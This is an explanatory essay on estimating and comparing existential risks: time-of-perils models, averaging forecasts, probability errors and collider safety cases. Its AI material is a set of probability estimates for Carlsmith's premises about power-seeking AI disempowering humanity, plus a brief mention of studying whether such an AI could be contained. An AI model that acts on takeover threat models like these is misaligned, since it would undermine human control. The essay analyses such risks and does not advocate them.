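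Thorstad relaxes some of the assumptions in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the 2022 paper. Lasting reductions in risk add less value than one might expect. At a risk of 20% a century, lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth 0.56v, and lowering it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. Growth in the value of each century can add much more. If people spread through space in all directions, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time, and a 10% relative cut in this century's risk would be worth 60.5v instead of 0.1v. With the same growth but a risk of 0.2% a century, that cut would be worth about 75 million v, so high risk still greatly reduces its value.

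### A time of perils

Many people who think the current risk is high do not expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, the risk might fall and stay low.

Suppose the dangerous period ends with this century, and the risk in every later century is q. The same sum then gives:

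Value of surviving this century = v + v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + … = v / q

With a later risk of 0.1% a century, survival is worth 1,000v, compared with 6v if the risk stays at 1 in 6. An absolute cut D in this century's risk is worth D times as much, so it becomes about 167 times as valuable. With Bostrom's population of a billion, each century contains a billion lives, and his cut of 10⁻⁸ saves:

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives saved by a cut of 10⁻⁸ |
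|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (this century too) | 6 | 60 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| Zero for a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure is in the bottom row. The figure in the top row is more than a million times smaller, although the population and the reduction in risk are the same.

The dangerous period also has to be short. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century until the period ends:

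| Later risk per century | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

The article's text gives 160v for two centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16v. In the last column, the period of safety is so distant that humanity is very unlikely to reach it, so it adds almost no value. Thorstad compares humanity's situation to that of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive, but if it lasts a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

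In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán models risk by year instead of by century, which makes it possible to value a programme whose effects soon fade. In one example, the extinction risk is about 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year afterwards, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for only the next five years is then worth about 28.6 years of value at today's level.

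### How much confidence in lasting safety is enough?

Nobody knows whether the risk will fall. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies to Thorstad that it doesn't have to be likely. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 1 in 6 and gives a 1% chance to its falling to one in a million after this century:

99% × 6v + 1% × 1,000,000v = about 10,000v

The unlikely case, lasting safety, provides nearly all of the value. Chappell argues that an expected value has to cover every credible model of the future, so showing that the most credible one has low stakes does not show that the expected value is low. On these figures, lasting safety would contribute less than the constant-risk case only if its probability were below about six in a million.

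A similar thing happens with a much smaller disagreement. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that someone who finds both equally credible should settle on a rate much closer to Ng's. Humanity can expect to survive 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. The average is 5,500 years, the same as for a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. The critique also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

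In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives a numerical version of the same reply. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys it first, then preventing a catastrophe is worth about one hundredth as much as it would be if lasting safety were guaranteed. Dividing Bostrom's most cautious estimate by 100 still leaves a million lives.

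The risk may not have to fall suddenly. A commenter on Chappell's essay first objected that a long future needs implausibly tiny risks in later centuries, but withdrew the objection after realising that a risk proportional to 1/n in the nth century could be enough. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century, 1 in 12 in the next, 1 in 18 in the one after and so on. Over Bostrom's billion years, surviving this century would then be worth about 870,000v. This value depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk were 1 in 2 this century, then 1 in 3, 1 in 4 and so on, survival would be worth only about 31v.

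Thorstad argues against relying on a time of perils because he finds the usual reasons for expecting one weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in much detail why this should happen soon or reduce the risk enough. Thorstad estimates that uniting the largest countries would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to them, far less than the change required.

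Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the risk on lists like Ord's comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but each country bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe and would prefer others to pay.

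Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of the risk on Ord's list. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take control of Earth.

These are good reasons not to assume that safety is coming, but they fall well short of showing that its probability is below six in a million. The 2022 paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and the later version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. A footnote in *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that Bentham's Bulldog emphasises, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. The commenter mhendric replies that the argument for reducing risk then depends on a dangerous technology that would also remove almost every other danger if people used it well, and that donors who doubt superintelligence is possible have no reason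 to accept this.

Chappell's reasoning also becomes unstable if the stakes have no limit. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the future's expected value is infinite because there is some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. Another commenter, Arepo, objects that the same chance exists whatever anyone does, so every option would have infinite expected value and the options could not be ranked.

### When the value of the future cancels

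An assessor can often rank two extinction risks without settling any of this. If both could happen this century, and survivors would face the same future whichever one they avoided, the value of survival multiplies both sides of the comparison. The invented budget from the previous section could reduce AI risk by 0.2 percentage points or pandemic risk by 0.67:

| Value of surviving this century | AI programme | Pandemic programme | Ratio |
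|---|---|---|---|
| 6v | 0.012v | 0.04v | 3.3 |
| 1,000v | 2v | 6.7v | 3.3 |

The pandemic programme is 3.3 times as good in both rows. Thorstad and Bostrom could agree on this ranking and still disagree about whether either programme is a better use of money than malaria prevention. The value of survival would no longer cancel out of the comparison if making AI safe also brought lasting safety from other dangers and preventing a pandemic did not.

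It also fails to cancel when only one of the scenarios destroys the whole future. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. That reasoning depends on humanity having a good chance of using those years. Take three invented scenarios:

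- extinction, with a probability of 1%
- a war that costs one century's value before civilisation recovers, with a probability of 10%
- a dictatorship that destroys 60% of the value of ten centuries and then falls, with a probability of 3%

| Scenario | Expected loss if risk stays at 1 in 6 | Expected loss if later risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.06v | 10v |
| War | 0.10v | 0.10v |
| Dictatorship | 0.09v | 0.18v |

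The ranking of the scenarios reverses completely depending on how long humanity can expect to survive. If it can expect only six more centuries, ten centuries of dictatorship cover most of its future and extinction destroys relatively little. If it can expect a thousand more centuries, both temporary disasters are minor compared with extinction.

If a catastrophe takes a fixed share of the whole future, its loss grows with the length of that future in the same proportion as extinction's. A dictatorship that destroyed 60% of the value of every later century would cause 60% of the loss from extinction, however long humanity lasted. Even a war might take a fixed share, since Thorstad cites population models in which wars and famines permanently reduce the number of future people, with an effect between a tenth and a hundredth as large as extinction's. At a tenth, a 10% chance of war would have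 the same expected loss as a 1% chance of extinction.

Scenarios in different centuries need one more factor, the chance that humanity is still alive when the later danger arrives. Suppose money could remove 0.01 percentage points from this century's extinction risk, or 0.02 points from the risk ten centuries from now, perhaps by diverting an asteroid early. If the risk is 1 in 6 in every century, humanity has only a 16% chance of lasting long enough for the asteroid to matter:

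This century: 0.01% × 6v = 0.0006v  
Ten centuries from now: 16% × 0.02% × 6v = 0.0002v

If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, that chance is 83%, and the asteroid ranks first:

This century: 0.01% × 1,000v = 0.10v  
Ten centuries from now: 83% × 0.02% × 1,000v = 0.17v

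## Combining uncertain estimates: means, medians and correlation

The calculations so far have mostly given each input a single value, but an assessor often has a range, such as 1% to 10%, or conflicting estimates from a dozen forecasters. Summarising each input and then multiplying the summaries can give a very different answer from multiplying first and summarising afterwards.

### The superforecasters' medians

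Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for superforecasters to review his report on power-seeking AI. The forecasters first answered a survey alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters joined them there. After a last round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median, or middle value, of everyone's final forecasts.

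| Premise (by 2070) | Median, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers humanity | 5% | 0.52% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.21% |

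The median forecasts for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%, but the median forecast for all six together was 1%. Both are well below Carlsmith's original 5%. The forecasters were more worried than he was about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards theirs. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise, because whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is partly an ethical question.

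The gap between 0.2% and 1% looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. The survey described that fallacy and asked the forecasters whether the product of their six numbers was higher than, lower than or the same as the probability they would have given without splitting up the scenario.

In answers to separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product, 2.4%, is compatible with the 1% because it covers another 130 years. The 40% is harder to reconcile with the 80% for APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith notes that AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but questions whether this justifies such a large gap.

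### Why medians do not multiply

A gap like the one between 0.2% and 1% can appear even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three forecasters estimate a scenario with two steps:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 6% |

Each forecaster multiplied correctly, but the product of the median estimates for the two steps is 1%, while the median estimate for the whole scenario is 6%. The step medians don't reflect A's high estimate for the first step or B's high estimate for the second, but each of these raises that forecaster's estimate for the whole scenario.

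Multiplying the medians can also give too high a figure. If C had given 60% to each step, the product of the medians would have been 36%, but the median for the whole scenario would still have been 6%.

The superforecasters' medians therefore can't show whether anyone committed the multiple-stage fallacy. To find out, an assessor has to multiply each person's six probabilities and compare the product with that person's overall forecast.

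### Means and covariance

Means are easier to combine, because there is an exact formula for the mean of a product. If E[X] stands for the mean of X, then:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if X and Y tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. In the table above, the mean for each step is 26.7%, and the mean for the whole scenario is 4.3%:

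Product of the means: 26.7% × 26.7% = 7.1%  
Covariance: −2.8%  
Mean of the products: 7.1% − 2.8% = 4.3%

The covariance is negative because the forecasters who gave one step a high probability gave the other a low one.

In a survey about AI, the covariance is more likely to be positive, since someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps a 20% chance and another gives each a 90% chance. Their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 53.1%, which average 26.6%. If we instead average their estimates for each step, we get 55%, and multiplying the six averages gives only 2.8%.

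The higher figure of 26.6% is correct if one of the two forecasters is right about AI and nobody knows which. The same reasoning applies when a hidden factor affects several steps.

### When each factor could be ten times too high or too low

Even if the inputs are independent, the mean of their product can be far above its median. This happens when someone knows each input only to within a power of ten, as is common for rare events.

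A lognormal distribution is a standard way to describe such an input. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it lies between those two limits. The standard deviation of its natural logarithm, σ, is then ln(10) / 1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is:

Mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = median × 2.66

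The mean is higher than the median because an overestimate raises the mean more than an underestimate by the same factor lowers it. If the median is 1, a value of 10 is 9 units above it, while a value of 0.1 is only 0.9 units below.

Medians do multiply for independent lognormal factors, and so do means. With three such factors:

Mean of the product / median of the product = 2.66³ = about 19

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a natural hazard has a well-established 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. A rival scenario begins with dangerous laboratory experiments, and the best guesses are 100 experiments, a 1 in 1,000 chance that each releases a pathogen, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a release causes an existential catastrophe:

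By medians: 100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.001%  
By means: 0.001% × 19 = 0.019%

If each of the three guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, the laboratory scenario is a tenth as likely as the natural hazard using medians, but almost twice as likely using means. The true product has only about an 11% chance of being as high as its mean of 0.019%. Most of that mean comes from the small chance that the risk is much higher.

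Lognormal distributions don't suit probabilities near 50%, since a 40% chance can't turn out to be ten times higher. Most of Carlsmith's premises have probabilities in this range, so the factor of 19 does not apply to his chain.

### The 1.6% estimate

The best-known attempt to put ranges on the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain is *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay by a health economist. The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone had already invented AGI, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and included a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately used AI to cause.

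The product of the average answers to the six questions was 18.7%, while the average direct estimate of the whole probability was 23.2%. The essay argues that 18.7% is misleading because it treats each average as if it were certain. Its own method is to pick a respondent's answer at random for each question separately, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times.

About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is an average of all 5,000 results.

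Low estimates dominate the product because high ones cannot make up for them. If four steps have a 60% chance each and a fifth has a 10% chance, the product is 1.3%. It stays at 1.3% even if the sixth step has a 100% chance, whereas six steps at 60% each give 4.7%.

The 1.6% also depends on an unusual average, the geometric mean of the odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For estimates of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, which is a probability of about 3.2%. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

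In a later discussion of the essay, the author gave the results for both kinds of average, and also for leaving each respondent's six answers together instead of mixing them:

| | Geometric mean of the odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Answers from the same 42 people can therefore support an estimate of 1.6% or 17.3%. Mixing the answers makes the six inputs independent, which removes the covariance between them and lowers the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.7%. The correlations therefore make a large difference to the arithmetic mean. The author acknowledges that the method breaks down if the inputs are strongly correlated, but thinks the correlations in the survey are too weak to change the main conclusion.

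A few extreme answers also strongly affect the geometric mean. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Which average a decision needs

Readers objected that an expected-value decision needs the arithmetic mean. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is either 0.1% or 10%, and both are equally likely. Out of 2,000 futures, 1,000 have the lower risk and contain one catastrophe, and the other 1,000 contain 100:

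Arithmetic mean: 101 / 2,000 = 5.05%  
Geometric mean of the odds: 1.0%

The law of total probability requires the first answer. Someone who used the second would refuse to pay 3% of the value at stake to remove the risk, although the expected loss is 5.05% of that value.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on combining expert opinions, adds that taking the geometric mean of the odds can produce inconsistent probabilities. In one example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.4%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each outcome a third. A commenter suggested scaling the three figures up to total 100%, but the author replied that the probability of the first outcome would then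 depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

The case for the geometric mean is that it often forecasts better than the arithmetic mean. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* used a simulation to suggest why. Forecasters who have seen more evidence tend to give more extreme probabilities, and the geometric mean gives extreme probabilities more influence. But the Metaculus forecasts in this test ranged only from 1% to 99%, so they are weak evidence about which mean to use for a risk of one in a million.

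Two examples from the same discussion show why no average is always right. In the first, nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine again say 1 in 100 million, because a long sequence is unlikely to turn up by chance. The tenth looked the sequence up, found it in the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

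The numbers are the same in both cases, but the tenth person deserves almost no weight in the first and nearly all the weight in the second. An assessor who can tell which case applies should set the weights accordingly and take a weighted arithmetic mean.

Sometimes the right combined estimate lies outside the range of the individual estimates. Suppose two experts both give a claim a 50% probability, then each finds independent evidence against it and drops to 25%. Their combined evidence should bring the probability down to 10%, but any average of their estimates would leave it at 25%.

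### When the whole distribution matters

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* expresses a mild preference for the geometric mean but says the argument over averages misses the point, which is to look at the whole distribution. An average may not describe any actual case. For example, the mean number of legs per person is slightly below two, but nobody has that number of legs.

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examines why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations. The usual approach is to multiply single best guesses for several factors, which implies that the universe should contain many civilisations. The paper replaces those guesses with realistic ranges and finds a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance of none. For example,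 a coin toss between 10 billion civilisations and zero has an average of 5 billion.

The comparison with AI risk is imperfect. The chance that there are no civilisations can't be worked out from their average number alone, whereas the probability of catastrophe is the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is.

The distribution does matter if people can find out how high the risk is before they act. The essay argues that a high-risk world might justify giving up much of AI's economic benefit, while in a low-risk world people could treat AI more like natural pandemics and respond heavily only if problems began. It recommends spending more on finding out which world we are in, especially by studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

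The earlier example shows how much that knowledge could be worth. The risk is 0.1% or 10% with even odds, a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a programme costing 3 units would remove the risk:

Never run the programme: 5.05  
Always run it: 3.00  
Find out first, then run it only if the risk is 10%: 50% × 3 + 50% × 0.1 = 1.55

Finding out is worth up to 1.45 units. If nobody can find out in time, only the mean of 5.05% affects the decision.

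The spread of respondents' estimates may not match the range of risk levels that are actually possible, however. One respondent might answer 50% because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss, and another because they think the problem is equally likely to be nearly harmless or nearly hopeless. Research could resolve the second respondent's uncertainty but not the first's. The survey collected only single numbers, so its results don't distinguish between the two.

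### When probability and loss are correlated

The covariance formula also applies when an assessor multiplies a probability by a loss. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is either 0.1% or 10%, with even odds. The loss is also uncertain, because humanity might otherwise have about one century's worth of value ahead of it or about 100, again with even odds. The expected loss, in centuries of value, depends on how the two uncertainties are related:

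| How probability and loss are related | Probability | Average loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability goes with high loss | 5.05% | 99.0 | 5.0 |
| Unrelated | 5.05% | 50.5 | 2.6 |
| High probability goes with low loss | 5.05% | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The separate estimates are the same in every row, but the expected loss varies by a factor of 50. A scenario with an expected loss of 1 would rank below this one in the first two rows and above it in the third.

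It is a mistake to use 50.5 centuries, the average over all possibilities, as the loss in every row. Catastrophes happen mostly in the worlds where the risk is 10%, so the average loss has to give those worlds more weight. In the bottom row, a catastrophe in those worlds loses only one century.

Existential risk this century could plausibly be correlated either negatively or positively with the length of the future at stake. If this century is dangerous because advanced technology always is, later centuries will probably be dangerous too, so the future at stake is short. If the danger comes from an AI powerful enough to protect survivors from everything else, a high risk now could go with a very long future.

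The correlation matters much less when the ranges are narrow. If the probability were 4% or 6% and the loss 80 or 100, the expected loss would be 4.6, 4.5 or 4.4, depending on the correlation. The correlation could then change the ranking only if another scenario's expected loss fell between 4.4 and 4.6.

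## Errors with percentages and very small probabilities

An assessor who picks the right average can still get the ranking wrong by misplacing a decimal point. Even people who understand probability well make such mistakes. Many of these mistakes produce a number that a reader can recognise as impossible, or at least suspicious, without redoing the calculation.

### Multiplying and cutting percentages

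The simplest mistake is to multiply percentages as if they were whole numbers. For 20% of 5%:

Wrong: 20 × 5 = 100, read as 100%  
Right: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 = 1%

Two events can't both happen more often than either one does, so a product of probabilities that is larger than any of its factors must be wrong. Counting possible futures is a useful check. If one event has a 20% chance, and a second has a 5% chance given the first, then out of 1,000 futures the first happens in 200 and both happen in 10, or 1% of the total. Percentage errors are harder to see in a spreadsheet, where typing 0.5 to mean 0.5% may enter a probability of 50%. Ord and colleagues cite audits of spreadsheets in everyday use that found error rates of around 88%.

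Relative cuts cause trouble because "a 10% cut" sounds like ten percentage points. For a 10% cut in a 2% risk:

Wrong: a fall of 10 percentage points  
Right: 2% × 10% = 0.2 points, from 2% to 1.8%

The wrong reading is easy to reject here because a 2% risk can't fall by more than two percentage points. A 1% cut in a 2% risk is easier to misread, because it could mean a fall to 1.98% or to 1%. The fall to 1% is 50 times as large.

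Comparing relative cuts in risks of different sizes can reverse a ranking. Suppose one programme would cut a 10% risk by 5%, and another would cut a 0.1% risk by 50%:

First programme: 10% × 5% = 0.5 points  
Second programme: 0.1% × 50% = 0.05 points

The second sounds ten times as effective, but the first removes ten times as much risk. When a risk is said to fall "by" some percentage, readers should look for the figures before and after. Bostrom's "millionth of a percentage point" is carefully worded, but it is still easy to enter as 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸.

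### Losing or reversing a condition

The superforecasters' 6% chance of catastrophe applied only if AGI arrived by 2070, which they thought 40% likely:

Wrong: risk from AGI = 6%  
Right: 40% × 6% = 2.4%

This mistake usually happens when someone quotes a probability and leaves out a word such as "if", "given" or "once". Readers can correct it by asking how likely the condition is and whether anything could go wrong without it.

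It is also easy to confuse P(A | B) with P(B | A). Suppose an assessor thinks that if an AI catastrophe happens, there is a 90% chance that an arms race came first. That does not mean an arms race has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chain rule gives the probability of both events in either order, so:

P(catastrophe | race) = P(race | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(race)

If the assessor gives the catastrophe a 4% chance and the race a 60% chance:

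Wrong: P(catastrophe | race) = 90%  
Right: 90% × 4% / 60% = 6%

If a race has a 60% chance of happening and a 90% chance of being followed by catastrophe, the chance of both is 54%. The assessor put the chance of any catastrophe at only 4%, so the estimates are inconsistent.

### Adding up the years

An annual risk of 1% does not become 100% over a century, because the chances of surviving each year have to be multiplied:

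| Risk each year | Wrong: add up 100 years | Right: 1 − (chance of surviving one year)¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.995% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 200% | 86.7% |

Adding annual probabilities gives the expected number of events, which is useful for disasters that can recur. A river with a 1% chance of flooding each year floods once a century on average, but it has a 37% chance of having no flood in a particular century. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a method of calculating it that would give more than 100% over a longer period is also wrong for a shorter one, although the error hardly matters while the total is below about 10%.

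### Rounding to zero or to 1%

Someone who rounds Ord's figures to the nearest whole per cent gives seven of his eleven risks a probability of zero. Nuclear war then looks no more likely than an asteroid catastrophe, though Ord considers it a thousand times as likely. A survey form whose lowest option is 1% has the opposite effect:

Wrong: 7 × 1% = 7%  
Right: the seven risks add up to 0.32%

Rounding a probability to zero is especially harmful in a chain of conditional probabilities, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. A column of zeros, or of identical 1% entries, is a reason to ask for the original numbers. Writing small probabilities in the form "1 in 10,000" and rounding only the final answer avoids both errors.

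### How people judge very small probabilities

Much of the thinking about rare events with large payoffs goes back to the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in an early form in 1713. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. Every possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected value:

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

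The sum grows without limit, so someone who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play. But half of all games pay just $2, and few people would pay much for a turn.

*The Mean, the Median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox* describes experiments in which people bid for hypothetical versions of the St. Petersburg game. Limiting the number of flips had only a weak effect on the bids, although it removes the rare huge prizes that make the expected value infinite. If play stops after ten flips, with no prize for ten tails, the expected value is $10. The number of times people could play had a much stronger effect. Both results fit the rule of thumb of judging a gamble by its median payoff instead of its mean. Stopping after ten flips doesn't change the median, but playing many games raises the median winnings per game.

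The experiments do not prove that people ignore small probabilities, because a bidder might doubt that anyone could pay the largest prizes, or might gain little from a second billion dollars. The bids also concern hypothetical monetary gains, so they are indirect evidence about how people would treat a small chance of extinction.

Still, judging existential risks by the median would be a serious mistake. The median number of deaths is zero for a catastrophe with a 1 in 30 chance and for one with a 1 in 30 million chance, so someone who used the median would spend nothing to prevent either.

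People don't always behave this way outside the laboratory. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that they routinely guard or insure against dangers with a probability of about one in a million.

### When the argument might be wrong

A probability like one in a billion almost always comes from an argument, since nobody has a billion similar cases to count. It is reliable only if that argument is sound. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million.

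The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they have every reason to be careful. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, though most came from rounding or copying, and many of those would not affect a conclusion. Physics may also be less prone to error than medicine.

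There is much less evidence for the other input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and the answer depends on it just as heavily:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

Allowing for the chance that a safety argument is flawed raises the estimated risk substantially only when there is some independent reason to take the danger seriously, because a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. For example, a faulty proof that whistling can't cause earthquakes would leave whistling as safe as before.

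When there is such a reason, the correction can change a ranking. Suppose a new experiment has a calculated risk of one in a billion, and a natural hazard has a risk of one in 10 million, based on a long geological record. The natural hazard looks 100 times as dangerous as the experiment. With the figures above, the correction raises the experiment's risk to one in a million, making it ten times as dangerous as the hazard.

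A comparison of two risks has to allow for errors in the arguments behind both estimates. If the calculated risks are one in a billion and one in a million, and each has a further chance of about one in a million that its argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, the corrected risks are about one in a million and two in a million. The larger risk is then about twice the smaller, instead of a thousand times, but their order is unchanged.

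Allowing for error raises an estimate of one in a billion, even if the error could just as easily have made the estimate too high, because a probability that small has almost no room to fall. Allowing for error lowers an estimate near 100%. It usually matters little for a middling probability, and Ord and colleagues suggest it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

Very confident forecasts about AI need to be corrected for the chance that their reasoning is wrong, as much as risk estimates in physics do. The strong optimist in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's table arrived at a 0.01% chance of doom. If that optimist admitted a 5% chance that their whole picture of AI was mistaken, and a 10% chance of doom in that case, the estimate would be about 0.5%, or 50 times as high.

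### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the planet into more of itself. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years, often at much higher energies, without destroying them.

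An influential analysis for RHIC used this evidence to put the strangelet risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error:

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.9999³⁰ = 0.3%

That is 1.5 million times the risk the analysis was trying to rule out.

The argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Earth's survival would therefore look the same to its inhabitants even if such disasters were common elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This gap had not hidden any danger, but the experts who wrote the safety case had missed it.

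Physicists gave three arguments that black holes produced by the LHC would not be dangerous. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

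Several arguments are much better than one if they don't share a weakness. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed are both flawed only one time in a million. But if a tenth of those flaws came from a shared cause, such as a mistaken physical theory, both would be flawed about one time in 10,000. That tenth is the beta factor, applied here to arguments instead of safeguards.

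Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied with the LHC safety report. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had properly argued for a figure that low. That is a fair criticism of the report as it stood, but the lack of a proper argument doesn't show that the true figure was above 0.15%.

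*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the LHC analysis, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such numbers are too small to be estimates of the actual risk once we account for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Even if that chance were only one in a billion, and a wrong argument led to disaster only one time in a billion, the combined probability would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

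### Pascal's mugging

If no probability can be reduced to zero, a large enough loss can offset any probability, however small. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two tiny risks cancel. This reply works for pencils because nobody can describe how either choice would cause a disaster, but it helps less when someone can.

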